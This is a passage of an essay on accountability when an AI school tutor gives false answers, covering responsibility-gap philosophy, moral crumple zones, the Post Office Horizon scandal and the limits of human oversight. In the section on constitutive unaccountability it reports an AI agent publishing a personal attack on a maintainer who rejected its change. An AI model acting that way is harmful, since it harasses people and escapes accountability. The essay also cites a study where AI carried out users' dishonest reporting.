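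The premise that the machine cannot be held responsible is the safest one here. Sparrow argues that people can hold a machine responsible only if they can punish it, and that they can punish it only if it can suffer in a way that would move others to sympathy. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes this for military robots, but no parent would accept penalizing the tutor as an answer to a complaint. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, also denies that machines act in the full sense, because they do nothing until a person starts them. He doubts that the person who presses the button should bear all the responsibility for what follows. That doubt is easy to share in the tutor's case, because the person who starts it is a thirteen-year-old typing a question.

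### What nobody could know and what nobody passed on

The argument that people are not responsible for what they could not know applies to harms that nobody could have foreseen. These are easy to confuse with harms that someone else, such as the vendor, foresaw or could have foreseen, but that the person accountable had no right to ask about. A teacher who must answer for an AI system can truthfully say "I did not know" in both cases. If nobody could have known, nobody is to blame and the argument succeeds. If the vendor knew, the vendor may be to blame, and the teacher's problem is that the information is in the vendor's files.

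Whether the vendor could have foreseen the tutor's error about the mill fire depends on how precisely one describes the error. Nobody foresaw that the tutor would blame strikers for a fire in 1871, and ordinary testing was very unlikely to turn up that sentence. But the vendor could have foreseen that the tutor would invent details about local events. It held the logs, and an afternoon of questions about small towns would probably have shown this. People normally judge foresight at this broader level. For example, a driver who speeds past a school and hits a child is responsible even if she could not have foreseen which child she would hit.

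Defenders of the argument therefore have to show that the general kind of harm was unforeseeable, which is much harder than showing that a particular sentence was. Matthias anticipates this point in a note, arguing that even if 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, errors are still possible, so the statistic does not help settle who is responsible for one. He may be right about the executive's half-hour wait, but a maker that knows its lifts' failure rate knows enough to be responsible for putting them on sale.

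Sometimes a system's developers lack the information too, because nobody collected it. The Information Commissioner's Office found some developers unsure about personal information in their training data. They really did not know, but they had the data and could have looked.

Matthias himself now seems to focus on the companies behind the technology. In 2023 he told The Irish Times that closing the responsibility gap means confronting big technology firms, naming Google and Apple, along with rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". His complaint is about power, and a powerful company can withhold information from a school even when its technology is perfectly predictable. The school then needs a right to demand the information, which a theory of blame cannot provide.

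### When ignorance is no excuse

Ignorance excuses a person only if it was not her own fault. Philosophers call ignorance that is her fault "culpable ignorance". A nurse who gives penicillin to an allergic patient may not have known about the allergy, but if she did not read the chart, people will blame her for that and therefore for the reaction. Tracing blame back this way requires an earlier moment when she could have found out, had reason to, and did not. The harm should also be the kind that people read charts to prevent.

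For the tutor, the earlier moment is usually the purchase. The superintendent, who runs the district, signed the contract. He had time to decide, staff to advise him and more bargaining power than anyone else in the schools. Language models are widely known to produce fluent falsehoods, so he had reason to ask how often the tutor did so and on which subjects. If he never asked, his ignorance is culpable, and a false story about the town's history is the sort of harm that asking might have prevented.

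If he asked and the vendor refused to answer, he knew he was buying a product whose reliability he could not establish. He cannot plead ignorance, because he chose to take that risk on behalf of 5,000 children. He may still have chosen well if, for example, he ran a careful trial and many of the pupils would otherwise have had no help with their homework. In that case he took a justified risk that turned out badly, and he owes the families an explanation and a correction but does not deserve their blame.

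Suppose instead that the district approved several tools and the history teacher picked the tutor from the list. She is then to blame for less. She could reasonably assume that the district had checked privacy, age limits and general accuracy, since that is the purpose of the list. But only she knew that she would set a task about the mill, and she could have tried the question on the tutor in five minutes. If she did not, she is partly at fault, though the fault is small, and the trial might have missed the error because the tutor's answers vary. She could not have learned what was in the system prompt or the training data, so she is not to blame for not knowing it.

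If the district ordered a teacher to use the tutor, no one can trace her ignorance to a decision she made. She is still responsible for noticing mistakes that a competent historian would notice, correcting them in class and reporting them. If she reported in October that the tutor was making up local history and the district kept it in her classroom, the district is responsible for later mistakes of that kind because it knew about the problem. Blaming her for those mistakes would make her what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a system she barely controlled.

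This way of dividing the blame follows the district's hierarchy. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke makes a similar reply to Sparrow, arguing that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for an autonomous weapon. The reply is weaker for schools because the developer and the vendor, who know most about the tutor, do not take orders from the superintendent.

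### Relying on textbooks, medicines and experts

A strict reading of the knowledge premise would make most professional work blameworthy. Teachers use textbooks without checking every date against the archives, and doctors prescribe medicines they could not test themselves, including some that nobody fully understands how they work. People do not usually consider this ignorance culpable, because other things make the reliance reasonable.

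| What supports reliance | Textbook | Medicine | The AI tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Editors and subject experts read it before publication | A regulator examines the trial results before sale | The district approved it after a trial; no outside body had to |
| Track record | Other teachers have used the same edition for years | Trials, then reports of side effects from doctors and patients | Short, and an update can make it out of date |
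| Stable content | Every copy of an edition has the same words | Every tablet has the same ingredients and dose | Each question gets a new answer, and suppliers can change the model or the prompt overnight |
| A liable maker | The publisher's name is on the cover, and it can correct the next edition | The manufacturer may have to compensate patients for a defective product | The vendor's terms may disclaim responsibility for accuracy |

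These supports explain why a doctor can be responsible for prescribing a medicine whose mechanism she does not understand. She can tell a patient that it helped most people like him in the trials, that a small percentage had a certain side effect, and that he should call her if he has it. She cannot predict from the statistics what will happen to this patient, but they show that prescribing the medicine was reasonable, which is what she has to defend. Responsibility therefore requires knowledge relevant to the person's own decision. A teacher needs some evidence of how often a language model is wrong about history, but she does not need to know how it works.

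Of these supports, the tutor most clearly lacks stable content, and this weakens the others. Approval in August covers only the version the district tried then. A good record over two terms shows little about a new model installed at Easter, which the district may not know about. In England, the Department for Education publishes product safety standards for generative AI, but publishing standards is different from testing each product and licensing its sale.

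Some AI products have more of these supports. An X-ray-reading program that a regulator has cleared and its maker keeps at a fixed version is closer to a medicine than to the tutor. A school could also bring its tutor closer to a medicine, for example by insisting on one version for the whole year.

Relying on an expert is different because the expert can explain how she knows something. If the town's archivist tells the teacher that a boiler started the fire, the teacher can ask how she knows, and the archivist can produce the inquiry's report or admit that she is guessing. She also has a reputation to lose. The AI tutor will answer the same question, but its answer is another prediction of likely text and may be unrelated to how it produced the first one.

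### Many hands

Responsibility gaps can arise without machine learning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that bureaucracies and corporations have long produced harms for which no individual seems to be to blame, because many people contributed to them. Nissenbaum described this as the problem of "many hands". Their example is a partly self-driving car. A driver operates it, one company built it, others supplied the software, other drivers' journeys provided data, and public agencies set the standards, regulated the traffic and licensed the driver. If the car crashes, each of them may have a legitimate excuse. AI makes this problem worse by adding more parties and making it harder for any of them to foresee what the whole system will do.

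The model could have invented the mill fire because it had read little about small towns and was instructed to sound confident. Limited knowledge does no harm if the model admits it, and the instruction does little harm when the model knows the subject, but together they produce confident inventions. The vendor combined them, and a party whose job is to combine the parts has less of an excuse than the people who made them.

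Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, use a formal model to analyze responsibility when nobody could have prevented a harm alone. In one of their examples, 15 kilograms of a pollutant will kill the fish in a river, factories A and B hold 20 kilograms each, and A decides before B whether to dump its load. If both dump their loads, B could not have saved the fish, because A's load was already enough to kill them. A could not have guaranteed their survival either, since B might have dumped its load whatever A did. If responsibility requires the power to prevent the outcome, neither factory is responsible.

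But if A had held back, B would have been able to save the fish, and would have been responsible for killing them. A is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible, which Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility. They extend the idea to further levels and prove that with *n* parties, each acting once and in order, somebody is always responsible at level *n* or below. They give the example of a conference paper that nobody reviews. A reviewer who ignores an assigned paper is responsible, but if the chair never assigned it, the chair is responsible for the fact that nobody is to blame.

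The superintendent is in the same position as the chair. He could not make the tutor truthful, but he could have insisted on a contract that required someone at the vendor to investigate errors and report back. If he signed a contract without that requirement, he is responsible for doing so, even if nobody is to blame for the false answer itself. The proof does not apply directly to the district, because the model assumes that each party knows what the earlier parties did, and the superintendent does not know what the developer did.

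Whether someone could have prevented a harm is also a doubtful test of responsibility. Beckers discusses two assassins who shoot a victim through the heart at the same moment. Neither could have saved the victim by not shooting, yet both are clearly responsible. By the same reasoning, the vendor could not excuse a reckless system prompt by showing that the developer's model would have invented the story anyway.

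### Whether there is a gap, and who might fill it

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps and think that Matthias and Sparrow described only one of them. A culpability gap exists when nobody deserves blame for a harm. A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain their conduct to others, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient why a program reached its diagnosis. A public accountability gap exists when officials who owe the public an account, in roughly the sense Mark Bovens defined, have handed decisions to programmers and contractors whom the public cannot question. An active responsibility gap exists when the people who design or use a system do not see preventing future harm as their job, or lack the skill or motivation to do it.

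In the mill case, the culpability gap is the most doubtful of the four, because the vendor and the superintendent may each deserve some blame. The other three are clear. The teacher cannot tell the parents why the tutor said what it did, the district is a public body that depends on a private company's files, and perhaps nobody at the vendor thought that local history was their concern. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose to address all four gaps by designing organisations and technology together for "meaningful human control". Systems would then respond to the relevant human reasons and abilities, though the paper only sketches how this would work.

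Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts philosophers by whether they believe in responsibility gaps and whether they worry about them. Daniel Tigard does not believe in them, and in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* he criticises both the pessimists who want to halt the technology and the optimists who want to bridge the gap, because both assume that technology has opened one. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible process that can accommodate new kinds of machine. Calderonio also lists Peter Königs among those who reject the gap, although Königs also argues that people need not be very concerned about any gaps that do occur.

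Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give several reasons for concern. People who can escape blame have less incentive to prevent harm, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. People who are angry but have no proper target may also look for a scapegoat. In the mill case, the most likely scapegoat is the history teacher.

A bridge sometimes collapses even though everyone took reasonable care, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller would accept the same for AI, provided that it reduces the overall risk, that each person's own risk is as small as possible, and that the tolerated failure rate is as low as the technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes people can set a standard of reasonable care for AI as they can for bridges, which is the point in dispute. Their objection is strong in education, which has no equivalent of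 engineers' tables, and the district has never decided how many false statements about history it would tolerate.

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp also shift attention from blame to risk. In their view, a harm from an autonomous machine is either blameless or traceable to designers, manufacturers or regulators, so there is no responsibility gap. They worry instead about a control gap, in which the machine has too little control over its own behaviour for its risks to be acceptable. Veluwenkamp later argued, in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective, and he divided it into epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. In the mill case, knowledge and control are indeed separate. The district can switch the tutor off but knows little about it, while the vendor has the logs but never meets the class.

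Other philosophers look for somebody to answer for the harm even if nobody is at fault. Calderonio cites Trystan Goetze for vicarious responsibility, in which one party answers for what another has done. Beckers gives the examples of a captain, who is responsible for everything that happens on the ship, and a parent, who is responsible for a child's behaviour. Sparrow compared programmers to parents to excuse them, because parents do not answer for children who have left their care. The tutor is still in its makers' care, since they can change it whenever they like.

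A person might also accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that the holder of a prestigious office could agree to answer for a machine's actions, even if that agreement is their only link to those actions. Maximilian Kiener has also defended the idea that people can take responsibility voluntarily. The superintendent could announce before the launch that complaints about the tutor come to him, which would be easy and would give parents someone senior to talk to. But without the logs he could apologise for what the tutor did and still be unable to explain it. Asking classroom teachers to volunteer would also be a sham, because they could not safely refuse.

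Kiener (2025) argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, with many agents responsible for the same harm. This describes the mill case better than the original argument does. It may not comfort the families, who could face four responsible parties, each blaming another.

Danaher goes furthest in the other direction, arguing in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and a machine could relieve people of the heavy burden of making them. An official who has to choose which of two children gets the last place in a special-needs unit might welcome that, but the parents of the child who is turned away might not. The argument does not extend to the mill fire, where there was a right answer that could be given without wronging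 anyone.

### The claim that some unaccountability is built in

Most of these philosophers assume that people could close the gap, or live with it, with the right arrangements. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that some combinations of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort". In these combinations, which they call constitutive unaccountability, no available party could both give an account and face the consequences.

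The study searched one database for publications on AI or algorithms containing words such as "unaccountable", and selected 15 from the results and from further papers found through citations. It also reanalysed 27 interviews with AI professionals from an earlier project, whose questions were not designed for this purpose. From these sources it derived 20 conditions, such as opacity, diffusion of responsibility between organisations, and the pursuit of profit. It then turned each condition into a question and applied the questions to OpenClaw, an open-source program that carries out long tasks on its own. It found 17 of the 20 conditions there.

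This is a reasonable way to build a vocabulary, but it cannot show how common the conditions are or that effort would fail to remove them. The search favoured writers who already thought in terms of unaccountability. One member of the team coded all the interviews, although the others reviewed the codes in regular meetings. The count of 17 is also less striking than it looks, because three of the questions ask whether the system has legal personhood, is a natural person, or can understand and learn from consequences, and the answer would be no for any AI product a school could buy. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that OpenClaw is an extreme case and that their findings may not hold in fields such as health care.

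The case is a real example of a missing party. An OpenClaw agent proposed a change to a widely used programming library, and when a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent used an identity that passed for human, and for over a week nobody could identify the person running it. The parents in the mill case, by contrast, can find the teacher, the district and the vendor in an afternoon, but they run into trouble when they ask for an explanation.

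Nguyen and colleagues also claim less than their headline suggests. They place the conditions along a continuum. An organisation can deal with confusion about who does what by allocating responsibility clearly. Most of the other conditions would require new rules or incentives, which the companies that benefit from the present ones are likely to resist. Accountability is impossible in principle only at the far end, because it would have to fall on a machine that cannot experience punishment or remorse, a point Sparrow made in 2007. They say that no effort can succeed while a combination of conditions persists, but a new contract or law would change the combination. The obstacles described as "built in" are therefore, in the tutor's case, mostly arrangements that people could alter.

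Before buying a system, a district could usefully ask one of their 20 questions: does the person who is formally responsible have the authority to intervene? The teacher whom the district ordered to use the tutor does not, but the superintendent could change that by letting her switch it off in her own lessons. When the problem is that the machine cannot bear responsibility, Nguyen and colleagues think governments can only relocate the burden, by making people liable regardless of fault, or contain it, by restricting where the system is used. Neither remedy requires proof that anyone knew what the tutor would say.

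## When blame falls on the nearest employee

Philosophers who write about the responsibility gap worry that a machine will do harm for which nobody deserves blame. The more likely problem for the history teacher is that people will blame her anyway. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In the accidents she studied, the person at the controls took the blame while the technology's reputation stayed intact. A single event can fit both ideas, because people can blame someone even when nobody deserves it.

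### Three accidents and a counterexample

Elish's oldest case is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators judged it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. It later emerged that a clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks and that the plant's managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

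In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped warning of a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft.

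Elish traces part of this to the rules. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, and US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight. When a bad handover from autopilot to pilot causes a crash, the pilot is the only part of the system that can be at fault under the rules.

Her third case is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. The local police chief nevertheless said early on that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the safety driver were possible. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

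Elish does not quantify this, but her idea implies a testable claim that after an automated system fails, the human nearest the failure gets more blame than their share of control justifies. Testing it requires measuring blame, using headlines, verdicts or surveys, and separately measuring control, for instance through an engineering investigation. Without a measure of control, anyone who sympathises with an operator can call the blame excessive, and nobody can check whether they are right.

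By that test, Three Mile Island is Elish's strongest case, because the plant's design led the operators to act on false information. The other two are more open to dispute. She accepts that the Air France pilots had enough information to recover, and the Uber driver was looking down shortly before the impact. Elish also chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they cannot show how common it is.

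Elish herself offers a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. A technician who typed commands quickly could trigger a dose while the screen showed an error, and would then repeat the dose. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the fault, and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had established it. If her account is right, misplaced blame should be most common where an event makes the news before anyone has investigated, and where the operator could see that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it.

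### The Post Office and Horizon

The clearest documented example comes from British post offices and involves Horizon, accounting software that Fujitsu supplied and the Post Office introduced to its branches from 1999. Horizon was not AI. It did not learn from data, and engineers could read its code.

Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of those branches. Their standard contract required them to repay without delay any loss caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, or by their assistants. When Horizon showed more money than was in the till, the Post Office treated the difference as a loss of that kind and demanded payment.

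A subpostmaster who thought Horizon's figure was wrong had few ways to show it. To keep trading after the end of an accounting period, she had to accept the figure, and the screen gave her no way to dispute it. If she declared that the cash matched when it did not, she risked a charge of false accounting. She could print some reports in the branch, but Fujitsu held the full record of transactions and the Post Office decided whether to ask for it. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, rang the helpline 91 times about his shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000. He could not afford a lawyer, lost the case in 2007, and went bankrupt when the court ordered him to pay costs of £321,000.

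Fujitsu's staff could also change a branch's accounts from their own offices without the subpostmaster knowing. The Post Office denied this for years. The access mattered to anyone accused of theft because it meant someone else could have altered the figures. In December 2019, in a case that 555 subpostmasters had brought, the High Court found that Fujitsu did have this access and that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls.

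#### The presumption that computers work

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before they relied on its records. Parliament repealed the section in 1999. When the repeal took effect in 2000, English courts went back to presuming that a computer was operating correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary, as *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a government call for evidence, describes the rule. According to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, the Post Office had argued for the change during the Law Commission's consultation, and it began prosecuting on Horizon evidence in the year the change took effect.

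A defendant could in principle rebut the presumption by producing evidence of a fault, but that evidence was in Fujitsu's files. She had to prove a defect in a system she could not examine. The prosecutor, who was also the party claiming the money, could have asked for the records.

Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, puts the number of subpostmasters convicted between 1999 and 2015 at more than 900, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, a rise from about eight a year to more than 50. Other counts range from over 700 to around 1,000, depending partly on whether they include cases brought by other prosecutors. A sudden rise in convictions that coincided with the arrival of new software should have made somebody at the Post Office suspect the software. An Act of Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024.

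#### The inquiry's findings so far

The public inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, gained the power to compel witnesses in June 2021 (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025). The first volume of his final report, published in July 2025, covers the victims' experiences and compensation. Williams called their ordeal "disastrous", according to the inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025). He found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of it, and that at least 59 had contemplated suicide. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports his view that Post Office bosses should have known the system was faulty but kept insisting it was accurate.

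The remaining five volumes cover who decided what and when. Williams (2026) wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* on 8 July that they were some months from ready, partly because the law requires him to warn everyone he intends to criticise and to consider their replies. Police have been waiting for the full report before recommending charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*. There were 15 suspects by the end of November 2026, according to headlines collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

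Postmasters have been compensated faster than senior figures have been held accountable. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports that the compensation schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants by 30 September 2026. In June 2026 the solicitors' regulator referred Jane MacLeod, the Post Office's former chief lawyer, to a disciplinary tribunal, one of the few professional proceedings against a senior figure. The referral concerns her failure to give oral evidence to the inquiry, which came after the main events. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* notes that her department ran the High Court case, on which the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money.

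#### Whether the presumption will go

The presumption remained in place after the scandal. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), that would have restored section 69. When the House of Lords returned to the subject in March, the government was planning to change the rules of court procedure, and peers complained that this would leave the presumption in place. Lord Beamish, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, thought ministers had set the wider reform aside as "too hard to deal with". Parallel Parliament records that peers also heard about a minister's letter describing stricter rules in France, where prosecutors must show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and in Germany, where systems must pass formal tests before a court relies on their output.

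The Ministry of Justice counters that the wrongful convictions resulted from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, New Law Journal reports, and it worries about delay if prosecutors had to prove the reliability of every text message. These are serious objections, and an organisation prepared to withhold evidence of faults might well have satisfied section 69 too. But the old rule at least required someone to vouch for the computer in each case, while the presumption let the Post Office prosecute without that assurance. The ministry's idea of treating text messages differently from software-generated evidence would address much of the concern about delay.

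Baroness Kidron asked in the March debate how someone harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system, according to Parallel Parliament's record. She was thinking of AI as well as accounting software. The subpostmasters waited two decades even though Fujitsu's engineers could at least trace a Horizon fault to a line of code. That may be impossible with a language model.

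Horizon fits Elish's claim better than any of her own cases, because a court established the limits of the subpostmasters' control independently of the blame. The subpostmasters had no control over the bugs but took all the blame for the resulting shortfalls. Elish, however, explains such misplaced blame largely by news coverage and the public's habit of trusting machines. At the Post Office, the blame fell on subpostmasters mainly because of a contract, a closed set of records and a rule of evidence. The Post Office benefited from all three and could enforce them.

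### What experiments have found

Researchers can control what people know about an accident in an experiment, but not in a real case. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, used bail decisions from Broward County, Florida, where a program called COMPAS scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. They ran two online experiments with US residents, analysing answers from 200 people in the first and 194 in the second. Each participant read eight short cases, which varied in whether the defendant got bail and whether he reoffended. In the first experiment, either an AI program or a human adviser recommended a decision to a judge. In the second, either an AI program or a human judge made the decision. Participants then rated their agreement with statements about that adviser or decision-maker on a scale from −3 to 3.

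Participants held humans more responsible than the AI for doing the job properly. They rated humans at least 0.2 points higher on statements about whose task it was, who had the authority and the skills, and who ought to oversee it. They also praised human decision-makers more, by 0.46 points. Ratings for blame, causing the outcome and a duty to compensate did not differ reliably between humans and the AI, and those for blame and compensation were low for both.

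This result is evidence against the idea that people are unwilling to blame a machine. It does not test Elish's claim, however, because participants in the first experiment rated only the adviser. They did not rate the judge, who always followed the advice and is the person in the crumple zone. The participants were also younger and more liberal than Americans in general, and finding no difference in samples of this size does not prove that there is none.

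Lima and colleagues note that their results partly conflict with research on self-driving cars. For example, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked participants to judge crashes in cars where a human and a machine shared control. When only one had made a mistake, participants mainly blamed that one, but when both had, they blamed the human more than the machine. These results support Elish when the human has also made a mistake, as in the Uber crash and the Air France cockpit, but not when the machine alone is at fault and people know it.

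Bernstein and co-authors (2025) asked 1,334 US adults, acting as mock jurors, to judge a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The study varied whether the radiologist had used an AI program and what the program had found. The table shows the share who thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care.

| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
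|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56% | 65% |
| It missed the abnormality too | 50% | 64% |
| It found the abnormality | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. When the AI made it too, the radiologist got little protection, since the small differences from the version without AI could be due to chance. When the AI got it right, the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist was higher than without AI, by 17 percentage points in one case and 14 in the other.

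This is uncomfortable for staff who work beside such a program, but it isn't quite a moral crumple zone. The radiologist had the final say, and in the versions that most hurt the radiologist's case, the software had worked. Jurors also judged only the radiologist, so they couldn't assign part of the blame to the vendor. The most useful finding for accountability is that jurors were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rate. When those in the brain-bleed case learned how often its warnings were false alarms, the share against the radiologist who had overruled it fell from 73 per cent to about half, because they had a reason why a careful doctor might have done so.

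The experiments support a narrower claim than Elish's. People blame a machine when they can see that it alone failed, but they blame the human when the human also erred or went against a machine that was right. No participant in these experiments judged a person who, like the history teacher, had followed bad advice from a system that nobody at the institution could inspect.

### The machine as an excuse

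The opposite worry is that staff and managers will blame the AI system to avoid responsibility themselves. Lima and colleagues describe two versions of this. Lawyers warn of "liability shields", where holding an AI system responsible protects the people who designed or used it. Philosophers write about "agency laundering", where people distance themselves from a suspect action by blaming an algorithm. The example they give is Facebook, which built the algorithm and sold the advertising, but blamed the algorithm after reporters found that advertisers could target antisemitic categories of user.

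The pandemic cancelled England's A-level exams in 2020, so the exam regulator, Ofqual, adjusted the grades teachers had submitted with a formula that drew on each school's past results. The formula used ordinary statistics, not AI. In August it lowered nearly 40 per cent of those grades, and the government abandoned it within days. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results. But ministers had asked Ofqual to keep grades in line with earlier years, and the formula had roughly done so. Ofqual's chief regulator resigned and the Department for Education's top official lost his post, while the education secretary kept his for another year.

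Experimental evidence suggests that people find a machine useful for deflecting blame even before anything has gone wrong. Köbis and colleagues, in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could leave the reporting to an AI and only had to tell it how much to favour profit over accuracy, fewer than one in five were honest. Delegating seems to have appealed to people because they did not have to tell the AI to lie.

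The evidence here is a handful of public cases and a dice game, so it doesn't show how often managers in schools or hospitals use AI as an excuse, or whether anyone believes them. Some people who blame the machine are right. A subpostmaster who said the computer had lost the money was correct, but the Post Office treated the explanation as an excuse.

### Rank and records

At the Post Office, telling the truth about Horizon's errors did not help a subpostmaster, because she had to prove them. Managers could answer any complaint by saying that the system was right, without having to produce evidence. Institutions tend to accept a senior person's account of a system until someone disproves it, but they expect a junior person to prove hers.

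In the mill case, the superintendent can tell two convenient stories. If parents are angry about the AI tutor, he can say the vendor's product misled the district, much as Johnson blamed the algorithm. If he wants to defend the purchase, he can say the tutor works well and the history teacher should have checked the answers, much as the Post Office defended Horizon and blamed its subpostmasters. He could even tell the first story to the newspapers and the second at her disciplinary meeting. The conversation logs could show whether other teachers' classes had the same trouble, but she cannot get them without his help or the vendor's.

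Senior staff do not always have access to the records. If the vendor refuses to release the logs, the superintendent may have to answer to the school board with no more information than the teacher had. A junior employee can be in a strong position if she has kept her own records. A pupil's screenshot of the answer about the strikers and an email dated October reporting similar errors would make it hard to claim that she alone had been careless.

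People blamed for a system's errors can also defend themselves better as a group. The Post Office told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon, and each looked like a lone dishonest shopkeeper. In May 2009 Computer Weekly published the stories of seven of them, and that September they formed a group. It took them another decade to reach the High Court, where the Post Office had to hand over Fujitsu's log of known errors.

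## What checking the outputs can and cannot achieve

Nobody at the school can inspect the model, so the usual remedy is for a person to read what it produces and correct it or stop it. The superintendent is appealing to this remedy if he says that the history teacher should have checked the tutor's answers. Policymakers call it human oversight, and the Department for Education's guidance in England depends on it. This is reasonable because a teacher who knows about the mill fire can see that a sentence is false without knowing how the model produced it. Whether she gets the chance to check depends on the product and on how the school organises her work.

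### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough knowledge to recognise an error and enough time to look for one, and she must see the output before it has any effect. She also needs the authority to override the system, and she must not suffer for using that authority.

It is hard to ensure that the people checking an AI system's outputs know enough to judge them. In *Beyond Text* (2025), a study in which school teachers tried out Anthropic's model Claude, some teachers were surprisingly uncritical of what it made for them. One teacher's animation of a chain reaction showed dominoes falling without touching one another. *Beyond Text* warns that polished charts and animations can make their content seem more precise than it is.

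Some faults don't show in any single output, however much the reviewer knows. Common Sense, a group that promotes healthy use of technology among young people, tested four AI assistants for teachers and found that they could produce biased outputs depending on a student's apparent race or background (Education Week, 2025). A teacher who reads one student's plan may find nothing wrong with it, because the bias lies in the difference between that plan and the one another student would have received.

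Many of the educators interviewed for *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025) limited the risk of false statements by using language models only for fixed material, which they could review before students saw it. Others let students use the models directly but taught them to check facts.

The Post Office's subpostmasters had no authority to reject Horizon's figure, even when they thought it was wrong, because they had to accept it to keep trading. The penalty for overruling a system can be less obvious. The verdicts of Bernstein's mock jurors suggest that a radiologist who wrongly overrules an AI program takes a greater legal risk than one who wrongly agrees with it.

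The same history teacher is in a very different position with a lesson-plan generator and with the live tutor.

| What she needs | With a lesson-plan generator | With the live tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | She chose the topic and knows it | Pupils choose the questions, some of them outside her subject |
| Time | One plan to read, the evening before | Thirty conversations at once, or one at ten at night |
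| Sight of the output before it acts | Pupils see only what she hands out | The pupil reads the answer first |
| Authority to override | She deletes the sentence | She can correct it in class, but only the suppliers can change the tutor |
| No penalty | Nobody notices the deletion | She may have to explain why her class has stopped using a product the district paid for |

With the generator, she can meet every condition on an ordinary day, though she is most likely to fall short on time. Some teachers report saving several hours of planning a week, but any careful checking reduces that saving. With the tutor, she has some of the necessary knowledge but very little of what the other conditions require.

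A teacher can also remove every false sentence from an AI-written lesson plan and still teach a duller lesson than one she would have written herself. Alp Sungu, Benjamin Lira and Angela Duckworth ran a randomised field experiment on teachers' use of generative AI, which Kirschner discusses in *Efficient ≠ Good*. According to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, students whose teachers had access to an AI teaching assistant felt less motivated to learn. Those whose teachers had been weaker instructors before the experiment also scored lower in their final exams.

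### What 300 correct messages prove

Staff can't read the tutor's messages in advance, so the district might ask them to read some afterwards. Suppose a team of teachers reads 300 messages drawn at random from the logs and finds no errors. The team wants to know how high the tutor's true error rate could still be.

- If a share *p* of all messages is wrong, a randomly drawn message is right with probability 1 − *p*.
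- All 300 are right with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.
- That probability falls to 5 per cent when *p* is 0.0099, or just under 1 per cent.

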